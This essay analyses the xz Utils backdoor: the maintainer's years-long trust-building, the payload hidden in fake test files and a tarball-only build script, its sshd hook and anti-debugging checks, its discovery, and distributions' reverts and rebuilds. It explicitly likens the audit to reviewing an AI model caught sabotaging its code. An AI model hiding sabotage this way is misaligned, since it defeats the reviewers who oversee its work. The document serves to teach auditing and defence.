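# The response to the xz Utils backdoor as a model for auditing a trusted contributor's work

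## The contributor and the backdoor, 2021 to March 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of programs that compress files without losing data. Its core is a library called liblzma, which other programs load to read or write the compressed formats. Linux systems use it for software packages, kernel images and archives of source code, so almost every Linux machine has a copy. In late March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in the two newest releases. The backdoor gave whoever held the right key a hidden way into a computer. Its author, who went by the name Jia Tan, was one of the project's two maintainers and had spent more than two years doing mostly useful work on the project.

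Withdrawing the two releases did not settle the matter, because a good deal of Tan's past work was already running on other people's machines. Tan was now a distrusted contributor, meaning an author whose past work others can no longer accept on trust, so somebody had to go through it and decide what to keep. Anyone who relied on an AI model's code and research for a year, and then caught the model sabotaging some of it, would face much the same job. The success of such a review depends a lot on where the author put the sabotage and how well they hid it, and analysts have worked out both in detail for the XZ case.

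### How code gets from a project to a computer

A project like XZ Utils keeps its source code in a public repository, using a system called Git. Anyone can propose a change, and each accepted change becomes a commit, a record with an author, a date and a message explaining it. A maintainer is someone authorized to accept changes and publish releases.

Most users get the software from a distribution rather than from the repository. A distribution is an operating system, such as Debian or Fedora, whose packagers collect, build and ship programs from thousands of projects. Farmer points out in *The XZ Utils Backdoor*, a set of university lecture slides, that these packagers do not maintain the components they package. Distributions are downstream of the project, as is everything else that later incorporates its code, such as system images and other programs.

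Distributions often build from the release tarball, a packaged archive of source code that a maintainer publishes for each version, rather than from the repository. The two normally differ because complex Unix software uses a tool called autoconf to generate a script that adapts the build to each machine, and maintainers usually add that script and its helper files only when they make the tarball. Packagers therefore expect a tarball to contain files that were never committed to the repository.

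Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox. Lasse Collin founded xz Utils and was for years its only maintainer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first patch to the project's mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges the first commit that carries Tan's address as author |
| April to June 2022 | Unknown accounts press Collin to hand over control |
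| 30 December 2022 | Tan merges commits directly, without Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan builds a release, version 5.4.2 |
| 23 February 2024 | Tan merges the backdoor's payload, disguised as test files |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan publishes 5.6.0, the first backdoored release |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes 5.6.1, with a repaired backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Freund privately warns Debian and other distributions |
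| 29 March 2024 | Freund publishes the warning |

### From first patch to co-maintainer

Tan's first patch added a settings file for text editors, and the second, a month later, fixed an apparent build problem. Cox considers these and the patches that followed them fine even in retrospect. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), written within weeks of the discovery, also reports no known malicious content in Tan's first contributions.

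Other people then began to complain on Tan's behalf. In April 2022, when Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that another was still waiting. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and added that Tan had been helping off-list and might get a bigger role. Kumar objected, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited how much he could care, and that this was an unpaid hobby project. Within a week, Kumar asked why Collin was waiting to hand the project over. Ens said sorry about the mental health issues and suggested passing the project on. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer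 already".

Mensching (2024), in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, quotes the exchange in order and points out that none of the people complaining offered to do any work, and that only the attacker offered help. Kumar and Ens were probably invented, though the evidence is circumstantial. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data, and concludes that they were likely fakes. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 307 mailing list messages and the project's GitHub records, and found other accounts with similarly narrow activity but no direct link between them and Tan.

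Tan gained authority gradually after that summer. By late September Tan was announcing plans for the next major release. In October Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, the site that came to host the code, and in November Collin changed the address for bug reports so that they went to both of them. Collin built his last release before the affair, 5.4.1, in January 2023. Accounts differ on some of the steps. Przymus and Durieux credit Tan with a release as early as December 2022, three months before the date Cox gives, and The Intercept (2024) called the exact timeline of the promotion unclear. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's web page to GitHub as well, but Collin, writing under his handle, Larhzu (2024), says that only he had access to the main website and the older Git server.

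Most of Tan's work with this access was routine and useful. Przymus and Durieux classified the changed lines in Tan's commits and found more lines of documentation and translations than of source code. Tan also maintained the automated tests, answered users' questions, and reviewed other people's patches reasonably well, even complicated ones. Only eight commits in XZ Utils contained malicious material. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Tan's total across several projects at more than 500 patches. An auditor who sampled a few dozen of them at random could easily have missed the malicious ones.

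A few changes are hard to classify as good or bad. In June 2023 someone called Hans Jansen sent two patches that made liblzma use "indirect functions", or ifuncs. An ifunc lets a library pick the fastest version of a routine for the processor by running a small piece of code, the resolver, when the program starts. Collin reworked the final commit and Tan merged it. The technique is legitimate and gave a small speed gain, but the backdoor relied on it eight months later. Cox notes that Jansen could have been making an innocent optimisation, but also that Jansen came back in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored release and has no other presence online. Przymus and Durieux leave the question open.

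Tan's identity remains unresolved. The AUTHORS file of XZ Utils now lists Tan as a co-maintainer from 2022 to 2024 and refers to "the team behind him".

### The two halves of the backdoor

Tan put the harmful code in the public repository, in a form people could not read, and put the instruction to use it in the release tarballs.

A compiled program among the source files would have looked suspicious, so Tan disguised it as test data. A compression library needs to be tested with odd and damaged compressed files, and XZ had kept a folder of these since long before Tan arrived. According to the folder's README, people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, so the files themselves were the best source available. Tan's two additions attracted no suspicion. Cox dates their arrival to 23 February 2024, while Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit a month earlier, to 22 January.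 Freund (2024) observed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files, a detail that might have exposed them.

The first file was disguised as a corrupt archive. Tan had taken a valid compressed stream and swapped a few byte values, tabs for spaces and hyphens for underscores, and swapping them back restored it. It contained a short script that opened the second file, discarded blocks of filler, undid a simple substitution cipher and decompressed the result into a longer script. The longer script extracted the backdoor itself from the same file and decrypted it. Every step used standard command-line tools that any build machine already has.

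The code that started the process was in build-to-host.m4, an autoconf helper file that Tan altered and included in the tarballs of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 but not in the Git repository. In *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox compares the altered file with the standard one. Tan had raised the version number, updated the copyright year and added a few cryptic lines. Cox judges these changes fairly plausible at a glance. The added lines find the test file without naming it, by searching the source tree for a file containing a line that ends in four hash signs, five letters or digits and four more hash signs. Only one file matches. The build then decodes that file and runs the result.

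*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes the trick as violating developers' expectations that compiling should use only source code and that test files should matter only when the tests run. A sandbox that enforces this separation of build phases keeps the backdoor out of liblzma, but nobody was using one on XZ.

Even with both halves present, the build added the backdoor only under certain conditions. The longer script checked for an x86-64 Linux target, the GCC compiler, the GNU linker, a shared library and working ifunc support. It also required signs that someone was building a Debian package or an RPM package, the format Fedora uses. Freund suspected that this last condition was meant to frustrate investigators, and it did, because a person who downloaded the tarball and compiled it by hand in the ordinary way got a clean library. If the checks passed, the script inserted a few lines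 in scattered parts of the build instructions that added the backdoor to liblzma.

### What it did to SSH logins

The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server program that lets administrators log in to Linux machines remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions patch sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when sshd is ready. The patch makes sshd load a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not apply the patch, so their versions of sshd never loaded the malicious code.

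When a program starts, Linux fills in a table with the addresses of the functions it will call from its libraries. For safety, sshd has the whole table filled in early and then made read-only. Ifunc resolvers run just before that lock. The backdoor replaced two of liblzma's resolvers, so it ran while the table was still writable. It waited for the entry for RSA_public_decrypt, a function that sshd calls when checking a key at login, and pointed that entry at its own code.

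From then on, an attacker with the matching private key could run any command on the machine without logging in. Everyone else could still log in, but more slowly. The code activated only if the program was running as /usr/sbin/sshd and without the settings that an interactive terminal normally provides. It also tried to detect some debugging tools. An investigator who started sshd from a command prompt would usually have seen nothing wrong.

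### Provision for later payloads

Tan had to repair the backdoor within two weeks of releasing it because it was causing errors in other people's tests. The repair meant replacing both test files. Tan's excuse, given in the commit message, was that the originals had come from random data on Tan's own machine and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them.

Version 5.6.1 contained a way to avoid such excuses in future. Its script searched the folder of test files for certain pairs of byte sequences. If it found a pair in a file, it would decode and run whatever lay between them. The security researcher Coldwind found two of these hooks, but no file in either tarball that contained the byte sequences. Coldwind and Cox both interpret the hooks as an extension system. Tan could have used it to deliver new code by adding one more test file to a folder full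 of them, without changing the existing files or the build scripts.

The tarballs of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 held no third payload, but any binary file added later could have become one as long as the altered build script stayed in use. For an auditor this is probably the nastiest part of the design, because judging each commit by what it did when it was added would not have been enough.

### How Freund found it

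The bug that Tan had to repair was the first warning. In early March, users of Fedora and related systems began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks whether programs misuse memory. Jones (2024), a Red Hat engineer who dealt with the Fedora packages, later described the events. Tan had been very insistent, by email, that Fedora take the new version. The packagers reported the errors to Tan, as was normal. They also switched off ifuncs in the coming Fedora 40, because the errors seemed to involve them, and so unknowingly disabled the backdoor. Tan committed a supposed fix on 8 March, which Cox calls a misdirection, and the real one the next day. Fedora 41, still in development, then moved to 5.6.1 with ifuncs switched back on.

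On 28 March, Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1, arguing that it fixed the Valgrind warning (Launchpad, *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, 2024).

Freund works on the database PostgreSQL and had no role in XZ or OpenSSH. He was measuring a very small difference in PostgreSQL's performance, so he had to keep other activity on his test machine to a minimum. He explains in a comment on the news site LWN (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*) that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately. A profiler traced that time to liblzma but could not match it to any named function. He then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated tests some weeks before.

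Freund measured the login delay only after he had become suspicious. He explained this in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), correcting the popular story that he began by noticing that a login took half a second too long. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he used the delay as a quick test of whether the backdoor was active. He needed a test because the problem sometimes vanished and then came back when he rebuilt the library, and it never appeared when he built from Git. For a while he therefore blamed Debian. He became convinced that something was badly wrong when he saw the build produce the same object file more than once, with different contents and at one point some 50 kilobytes larger. Eventually he traced the fault to the tarballs that Tan had published.

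No review had found any of it. Collin himself had reworked the ifunc code, and Git records him as the committer of a February change that quietly disabled a sandbox check. On the evening of the disclosure, Adams remarked on Fedora's mailing list that the project's other committer did not seem to be reviewing anything. That was harsh on a tired volunteer but hard to dispute. The distributions missed it too. Jones thought his team would very probably have missed the problem even after days of inspecting the tarball, and he pointed out that reading the commits could not have revealed the first step, which was not in them.

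Anyone who compared build-to-host.m4 with the standard copy would have seen that the two differed, and could have asked why. But they would have needed a reason to pick out that file from the many legitimate helper files in the tarball, and Tan had taken care not to give them one. Freund wrote on LWN that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences": an idle machine, a stream of failed logins from strangers scanning the internet, and his memory of an error message from weeks earlier.

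An unrelated change to systemd might also have stopped the attack. On 5 March its developers merged a change that stopped their library from linking to liblzma, part of a series meant to reduce the library's dependencies. This would apparently have cut the backdoor off from sshd, but only on systems that had adopted the new version. By 29 March the backdoored releases had reached Debian's testing and unstable branches, the Fedora 40 beta and the development version of Fedora 41.

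## The first days: how far back to go, March and April 2024

Debian removed the second backdoored release, 5.6.1, less than a day after accepting it. According to the package changelog (Debian, 2025), 5.6.1 entered the unstable branch late in the evening of 27 March 2024. The next afternoon Salvatore Bonaccorso, of Debian's security team, replaced it with the code from 5.4.5. Freund had only just warned the distributions privately, and the public message came a day later.

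A revert point is the earlier version that a project or distribution returns to once it distrusts a contributor. Debian's was 5.4.5. Packaging history explains this choice better than any judgement about Tan's work. Debian's security advisory DSA-5649-1 (Bonaccorso, 2024) treated every version from 5.5.1alpha, uploaded on 1 February, to 5.6.1 as compromised, and 5.4.5 was the last version packaged before those. Package managers normally install only higher version numbers, so Debian labelled the old code 5.6.1+really5.4.5, which let it install as an upgrade on machines with the backdoor.

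In the Debian discussion *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, Bonaccorso called the revert to 5.4.5 an emergency stop-gap, made because the known payload was active only in particular versions. The security team did not claim to have checked 5.4.5. Nobody yet knew everything the payload did, or whether Tan had prepared other steps earlier. The team considered going back further, to 5.4.2, as Gentoo had, or to 5.4.1, which Debian's stable release already used.

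Alex Murray turned down Tan's request for Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1 about twelve hours before Freund's public warning. The only reason Murray gave on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, was that Debian had reverted it. Five hours later another developer, Adrien Nader, remarked in the same report that Ubuntu was on 5.6.0 and so no longer matched Debian.

### What each project went back to

Other projects made the same decision within days. Some went back two weeks and others more than three years.

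| Project | Version | Reason | Tan's work left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine (as reported) | 5.6.1 with regenerated build scripts | Removes the trigger | All the committed code |
| NixOS, first revert | 5.6.0 | Someone had tampered with the 5.6.1 tarball | All but the last two weeks |
| Homebrew | 5.4.6 | 5.6.x no longer trustworthy | Changes up to January 2024 |
| Julia, by default | 5.4.6 | No known vulnerability | Changes up to January 2024 |
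| Debian | 5.4.5 | Emergency stop-gap | Changes up to November 2023 |
| FreeBSD | 5.4.5 | Avoids false alarms from scanners | Changes up to November 2023 |
| Arch (a request) | 5.4.5 | Debian's choice | Changes up to November 2023 |
| Gentoo | 5.4.2 | Sheds more of Tan's work | Changes up to March 2023 |
| OpenCSW | 5.2.9 | Believed free of Tan's code | Some changes from 2022 |
| Julia, on request | 5.2.5 plus one security patch | No commits by Tan | None |

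Several of these projects were probably never in danger. FreeBSD (2024), an operating system separate from Linux, strips out the test files and build scripts when it imports xz, so the backdoor could not have assembled itself there. Its developers reverted anyway, mainly because some security scanners judge risk by version number alone. The maintainers of Homebrew, a package manager best known on the Mac, also believed their builds were clean but forced a downgrade as a precaution, according to a reader's comment quoting them under *xz Backdoor* (2024), a blog post collecting reactions. Arch Linux's *Backdoor found in xz 5.6.1* likewise describes Arch as most likely safe, but asks for 5.4.5 so that users would not be running software that a malicious actor was known to have touched.

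The first NixOS revert was an understandable mistake. The commit *Revert "xz: 5.6.0 -> 5.6.1"* (2024) cites Freund's warning but restores 5.6.0, which also had the backdoor. The mistake probably did no harm, because sshd on NixOS never loaded liblzma, but it shows how easily someone in a hurry can assume that the previous version is the last good one.

Unusually, Alpine reportedly did not go back at all. Nurpmeso (2024), in *Switching away from XZ*, a message to the mailing list of the small distribution CRUX, describes Alpine as staying on 5.6.1 and running autoreconf, a tool that regenerates the build scripts. That step was not enough on its own. Debian's packaging had used autoreconf since October 2022, but its builds of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 were still backdoored because the tampered helper file was among the tool's inputs. Regenerating the scripts helps when the source comes from Git, where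 that file was absent. Alpine was also protected by its choice of C library, since Freund thought the backdoor could work only with glibc, the usual one on Linux, and Alpine uses a different one.

The registry for the Julia programming language, which also distributes ready-made libraries, ended up with two xz versions to fall back on. *PSA*, a thread on Julia's forum, begins with an announcement that the registry had withdrawn 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, although neither build contained the backdoor's known byte pattern. That left 5.4.6 as the default. Another participant then checked the history and found that commits from Tan's account first appeared in 5.2.6. The registry soon offered 5.2.5, the last version without them, with a single security patch added, but users had to request it by number. The default was still 5.4.6, whose release tag Tan had signed.

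The same thread lists openSUSE's rolling version, Tumbleweed, Kali Linux and Fedora's development branch as affected. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise and Amazon Linux were unaffected.

In the Fedora mailing list thread where Adams had complained about the lack of review, Kevin Kofler proposed forking the project, or continuing it separately under other people. Richard Jones, the engineer who had dealt with Tan over the Fedora packages, reluctantly agreed in part. He wrote that any commit or release by Tan or "Hans Jansen" was suspect until proven otherwise, and those went back two years or more. Only the last row of the table would meet that standard.

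### The case for going back further

Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, argued for the stricter standard in a bug report to Debian and in an essay, *Reflections on distrusting xz*. He said that removing the known backdoor was not enough while everyone kept running other code by the same author, because someone who had spent two years getting into the project might well have planted something else.

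A compression library would have been a good place for a second backdoor. Linux systems use xz to unpack both the source code of other programs and the packages they install, so a hidden flaw in the decompressor, triggered by a specially prepared archive, could alter other software as it was unpacked. Hess said he had found no such flaw, but he thought there were signs of larger plans, among them the sandbox check that Tan had quietly disabled in February. The sandbox confines the xz command and has nothing to do with SSH logins, so the known backdoor would have worked without disabling it. A developer quoted in *xz Backdoor* noted that Tan had switched it off with one stray full stop, a week after Collin had improved it.

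The opposite reasoning appears in Launchpad's *Publishing details*, the changelog of an unofficial package archive for Ubuntu. Its maintainer stayed on 5.4.6 because the backdoor relied on ifuncs, which no version before 5.5.1alpha supported. This reasoning is sound, but it covers only the backdoor that Freund had found. The maintainer also patched Tan's name out of the documentation, which could not have made the program safer.

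Hess wanted Debian to go back to a version with none of Tan's changes. The alternative was to read them all, and people disagreed about how many there were. Jeffrey Walton, a user of OpenCSW, which packages free software for the Solaris operating system, cited Hess's report and said more than 700 commits needed auditing. The manual for defected, a tool that looks for odd patterns in commit records, gives a count of 450 with Tan as author. Hess's figure was larger because it included everything committed after Tan gained direct access, since someone with that access can record a commit under another person's name. This was a reasonable worry because nobody had signed the commits cryptographically. Collin's later review notes on the project's website, Tukaani, report no signs of such fraud.

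Finding a version without any of Tan's code was also harder than it looked. Walton told OpenCSW's maintainers that they would have to go back to the 5.2 series. Dogan (2024), in *CSWxz and CVE-2024-3094*, replied by dropping a planned return to 5.4 and choosing 5.2.9, accepting its known security problems because it should at least contain no code from Tan. But xz's maintainers had been copying fixes back into the old series, and Tan's commits begin at 5.2.6, so 5.2.9 also contained Tan's code. Searching the history by author would have quickly shown this.

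### What an older version costs

Dogan's remark about security problems points to the most common objection, that old versions lack fixes. This objection is fairly weak. Julia's 5.2.5 needed one patch, for a 2022 hole that let a maliciously named file misuse the xzgrep search script, and Debian had been shipping 5.2.5 with that patch since April 2022. Debian has continued to maintain the version. Its *News for package xz-utils* records another security update to 5.2.5 in July 2026, and its *xz-utils* page lists security versions of both 5.2.5 and 5.4.1. Collin (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*, reports fixing an invalid memory write in the 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 branches as well as the current one.

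Newer versions also have vulnerabilities that older ones lack. In 2025 a tester found that the multithreaded decompressor could free memory too early. Tukaani's *threaded decoder early free* lists fixes for the 5.4 branch and later ones. Collin did not need to fix 5.2 because multithreaded decompression was added in 5.4.0. For the old branches he published a patch but no new release packages, so projects that stay on those branches have to apply the patch themselves. Debian has a security team to do this, but a project like OpenCSW may have only one volunteer.

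The objection about breaking other programs is much stronger. A library offers its functions under fixed names, called symbols, and a program built for a newer version may fail if the older one lacks a symbol it uses. FreeBSD had this problem even though it went back only from 5.6.0 to 5.4.5. The function lzma_mt_block_size was internal in 5.4.5 but public in 5.6.0, so after the revert FreeBSD had to make a second change to make it public again.

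Debian had a subtler version of the problem. A package built against 5.6.0 could declare that it needed liblzma 5.6.0 or later. Version 5.6.1+really5.4.5 satisfied that requirement but lacked the new functions. Debian corrected the declared requirement in July 2024, more than three months after the revert, when Ben Hutchings pointed it out.

Those side effects came from undoing about a month of releases. Going back to before Tan would also have removed everything added in 5.4, and Hess himself warned that this would break dpkg, the program that installs Debian's packages. Debian would then have had trouble delivering the repair. Julia could safely offer 5.2.5 because it was an optional package that no operating system depended on.

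Reverting to an older version also meant smaller losses in speed and features, though few people would keep a suspect library to avoid them. An Ubuntu developer had measured decompression as 60% faster in 5.6.0 on ordinary PC processors, according to Launchpad's *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*. FreeBSD's revert dropped a new filter for compressing programs built for RISC-V processors.

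Hess was right that 5.4.5 had not been shown to be trustworthy, but Debian was also right that it could not simply return to a version from 2020. The best option that week was probably 5.4.1, which Collin had built and Debian's stable users were already running. Somebody would still have had to read the changes Tan made in 2022, but 5.4.1 left out more than a year of Tan's later work, so there were far fewer changes to read. Debian considered 5.4.1 but stayed with 5.4.5.

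Collin later reported in his notes on Tukaani that the changes copied from the main branch to 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 were in order, so a review of the main branch would cover all of them apart from translations. This made the difference between the revert points matter less, but nobody could have known it in the first days.

### Giving up xz altogether

Some people wanted to stop using the program. Eddie Chapman told Gentoo's developers on 30 March that, after a malicious actor had been a key maintainer for years, perhaps no audit could ever restore confidence in something as complex as a decompressor. Chapman would not use xz, even to unpack files without administrator rights, until somebody rewrote it. Schwartz (2024) replied in *Current unavoidable use of xz utils in Gentoo* that it was enough to go back to the version before the campaign to take over the project.

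Schwartz's principle is sensible, but Gentoo did not follow it when it reverted to 5.4.2. By the dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, that version came out about nine months after the campaign against Collin and was the first release Tan built. The thread ran to more than sixty messages over two weeks.

Chapman's position also depends on how much a system needs the xz format. CRUX lets its users choose the compression for built packages, and Nurpmeso already used zstd, a newer format that unpacks faster. But a distribution does not control which format other projects use for their source archives, so it still needs a way to read xz files. Zstd is also not better at everything. In the LWN discussion where andresfreund had explained the discovery, a reader called chris_se posted measurements to rebut the claim that there was no reason to use xz, while granting that zstd probably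 decompresses faster. A rewrite would have replaced code that had one known bad author with new code that nobody had yet tested.

Distrust of the code began to spread to people who had handled it. In the message that Nurpmeso was answering, Jörg Sonnenberger complained that volunteers who had merged one of Tan's commits were being treated as possible plants. He thought this was more harmful than anything else under discussion because it would drive volunteers away. The complaint has some merit, because Tan had also contributed to other projects, and the people who had accepted those patches were best placed to say what was in them.

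### GitHub locks the repository

Within hours of the disclosure, GitHub suspended Tan's account, Collin's account and the project's repository. It had good reason to act quickly, because anyone could download the backdoored tarballs from its servers. But suspending the repository also hid the commit history that investigators wanted to read.

After the links in Freund's report stopped working, Alexander Patrakov reposted it to the same mailing list on 30 March with links to a mirror, so that readers could see the commits it described. Axel Beckert replied that this was a mirror of Collin's server, not of the repository Tan had been using. It lacked Tan's most recent commit on GitHub, which had shortened the instructions for reporting security problems. Collin's server showed an error page in web browsers, but anyone could still copy the whole repository with Git.

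In *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, an early account, the developer Evan Boehs objected that GitHub's disabling of the repositories kept people from auditing Tan's changes unless they found a mirror. He called the suspension of Collin's account "completely disgraceful". Collin was the only person who knew the code well and had a right to repair it. GitHub restored his account on 2 April and the repositories on 9 April, eleven days after the public warning.

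The block also added false entries to the record. Collin, writing as Larhzu, reports that GitHub closed every open pull request, or change proposed by outsiders, and marked them all as closed by him on 5 April, though he had closed none. When he tried to reopen them a week later, GitHub closed them again under his name. Someone relying on GitHub alone would see the remaining maintainer apparently rejecting everyone's contributions during the investigation.

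On 5 April the block also led Collin to delete two of Tan's commits by accident, when he overwrote part of the history of the project's Java version on GitHub. He explains that he had kept working on his own server during the block and had no local copy of the two commits, which he describes as harmless.

The damage stayed small because many people already had full copies of the Git repository, which include its history, and because Collin had kept his old server running when the project moved to GitHub. But the discussions attached to pull requests exist only on GitHub, and an ordinary copy of the repository leaves them out. For an audit, it would have been better to stop the downloads and freeze the repository in a readable state.

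### Doubts about the old tarballs

Reverting to any old release assumed that it had not been altered since it came out. Within an hour of Freund's public message, Alex Gaynor asked on the mailing list whether people who built their own copies should switch to a release before 5.6.0. Anthony Liguori replied in the same thread that he would not trust anything from the project's website, not even older tarballs. He reasoned that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could easily have altered the older tarballs.

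A maintainer signs a tarball with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. Collin later explained that he and Tan had each signed their own releases, and that Tan had access only to the files hosted on GitHub. Liguori's fear was therefore justified for Tan's releases, which Tan could have replaced and signed again. It did not apply to Collin's releases unless Tan had stolen Collin's key, and no evidence of that has appeared.

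People could also check without taking Collin's word. The people who built Julia's untainted package verified the 5.2.5 tag and the security patch against Collin's public key. NixOS records a cryptographic fingerprint of each tarball in its build instructions, so a file swapped later would no longer match. These checks work well against tampering after publication.

Signatures are no help when the person who made the release is the attacker. The tarballs of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had valid signatures from Tan. So did 5.4.6, and according to the dates in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Collin had built no release since 5.4.1, so 5.4.5 was Tan's work too. The two most popular revert points were therefore releases that Tan had put together. This mattered because the decisive file in the backdoor had been in the tarball and not in the commits. FreeBSD was partly protected because it threw away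 the build scripts. Debian stayed on 5.4.5 for eleven weeks, until it adopted Collin's cleaned-up release, 5.6.2, in mid-June.

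## Tracing where the code and its author had been, 2024 to 2025

Reverting xz removed the backdoor from every machine that installed the update. But by then the backdoored library had been installed for about a month on servers where distributions build their other software, and Tan had sent changes to projects besides xz. Volunteers had to find out what else the code might have altered and what else Tan had written.

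### Why the build machines were a problem

A distribution compiles its packages on dedicated servers. For each package, the server sets up a clean environment, installs the compilers and libraries it needs, then runs the build. On Debian and Ubuntu, apt and dpkg do the installing, and both load liblzma. During the weeks when the backdoored version was in use, Tan's library was therefore running with full rights over the environment before the compiler started.

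Code in that position could alter the compiler, or change a source file while unpacking it. The finished program would then contain the alteration even if its own source was clean and it had nothing to do with compression. If that program was a build tool, it could pass the damage on to anything built with it later, even after the distribution had replaced xz.

The backdoor that Freund found did not tamper with other packages as they were built, because it stayed inactive in any program except sshd. But at the end of March researchers were still analyzing the payload, and Ubuntu chose not to wait for them. A developer explained why in *What's happening in Noble repositories?*, a thread on the distribution's forum. Most programs load liblzma when they start instead of containing a copy, so going back to the old library was enough to make them safe to run. But the compromised library had been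 present during the build of every amd64 package since 26 February, so Ubuntu decided to treat all of those packages as "tainted". (Amd64 is the distributions' name for the ordinary 64-bit PC processor, the only kind the backdoor worked on.)

A developer using the name vorlon counted 7,207 of them in Ubuntu 24.04 (Noble Numbat), which was then a few weeks from release. The plan was to copy the last good version of each package, one by one, into Noble's updates repository, delete the newer binaries, and only then rebuild everything from unchanged source. Deleting was the slowest step because Launchpad, which hosts Ubuntu's packages, handles removals badly.

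The Easter weekend was confusing for people already testing Noble. Their graphics drivers and Linux kernel reverted to older versions, and some programs would not install because they needed an exact version of a library that was no longer available. Ubuntu was also partway through changing how its software stores dates, which affected many of the same libraries, so testers had trouble telling which change had caused which error. One participant advised against using Noble for any real work until the disruption was over.

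Another participant tried to reassure others, perhaps wrongly, that the malicious version had only reached "proposed", the area where new packages wait for testing. Launchpad's *Change log for xz-utils package in Ubuntu* (2024) lists 5.6.0 as moved from "proposed" into Noble itself and later deleted. How far the package had got made no difference to the rebuild, since the build environments had used it either way, but it mattered to anyone running Noble.

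On 3 April, Zemczak (2024) announced in *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, would remove every binary built for Noble since 26 February and rebuild it in a new build environment. The beta release moved from 4 to 11 April, a minor inconvenience for a release that people would run for years. But a rebuild only replaces the doubtful packages, so it could not show whether the backdoor had altered any of them.

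### Debian's clean-up

Debian's stable release never contained the backdoored xz, but its unstable branch did, and the same servers build packages for unstable and security updates for stable. Debian had planned to publish version 12.6, a collection of fixes for the stable release, on 6 April. In *Upcoming stable point release (12.6)*, Adam (2024) postponed it without setting a new date, and Norwood explained on Debian's news feed that the project was investigating the effects on its package archive. Debian (2024) released 12.6 on 29 June, twelve weeks late. Debian continued to send out urgent security fixes separately, which limited the harm from the delay.

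Debian's archive team coordinated the work through a public tracker, described in Debian's *Xz 2024 Incident*, and invited every team that might be affected. The tracker included a short guide to trying a demonstration exploit against an SSH server. At least a year after the incident, six of its twelve issues were still open, according to Debian's issue list. Three were about withdrawing old copies of the software, namely the affected cloud images, the images on Microsoft's Azure service, and the packages in Debian's snapshot archive, which keeps past versions of everything Debian has shipped. A fourth was a request for new virtual machines to run piuparts, a tool that tests packages by installing and removing them and so might well have run the backdoored one. The other two concerned an in-person debriefing and whether to downgrade xz further.

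The work may have been done even if an issue is still open. Debian in effect settled the downgrade question when it adopted Collin's cleaned-up release in June 2024, yet that issue stayed open too. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the list which of the other five jobs are finished. Teams under pressure often forget to close tickets, but this leaves an awkward gap in the record of where compromised code went.

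The request about cloud images is an example of this kind of tracing. A cloud image is a ready-made copy of an operating system that customers start on a rented server, and Debian publishes new ones for its development branches every day. Each comes with a manifest, a text file that lists the package versions inside, so affected images can be identified without searching the images themselves. Vandegrift (2024), in *pull images with compromised xz packages*, used a manifest to work out that Debian should withdraw all unstable images since 27 February and all testing images from 5 to 28 March.

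The answer was still rough. Vandegrift had looked only at the Azure amd64 manifests, because they came first in the directory, and could not explain why unstable images still listed 5.6.0 after Debian had reverted the package. Vandegrift also lacked the access to remove anything and had to ask colleagues to do it.

### Whether to wipe a server

Some projects had run the backdoored library on their own servers and had to decide how to respond. Progress Linux, a small distribution based on Debian, was badly exposed because both its Git server and the main server for its package repository had been running affected versions. Progress Linux's *A backdoor in xz-utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) reports that an audit of all its repositories and packages found no sign of a compromise. The project rebuilt everything anyway. One of the servers had held a passphrase-protected key for signing packages,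 and anyone who had copied the key and worked out the passphrase could have signed malicious packages as Progress Linux.

The project locked its systems on 30 March and set up a new computer with no network connection the next day. It wiped its first server and, on 1 April, generated new signing and login keys on the isolated machine. By 8 April it had rebuilt its stable repository. Fourteen other tasks remained, including rebuilding packages for other processors, regenerating the older releases and finding a sponsor for two hardware devices to hold the new keys.

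Progress Linux described this as the only way to be completely sure of its integrity. This slightly overstates it, because the rebuilt packages still depended on source code from thousands of other projects. But the reasoning about the key was sound. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence when nobody yet knows what traces an intruder would have left, and stealing the key would have left none on the server.

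Sourceware, which hosts the GCC compiler and other basic development tools, had a much easier cleanup. In *Security warning about xz library compromise*, Wielaard (2024) reports resetting three build containers on the evening of the disclosure. A container is an isolated environment that an administrator can delete and rebuild from saved instructions. Nothing else needed cleaning because these three had no SSH server installed and ran on virtual machines separate from Sourceware's main hosts and backups.

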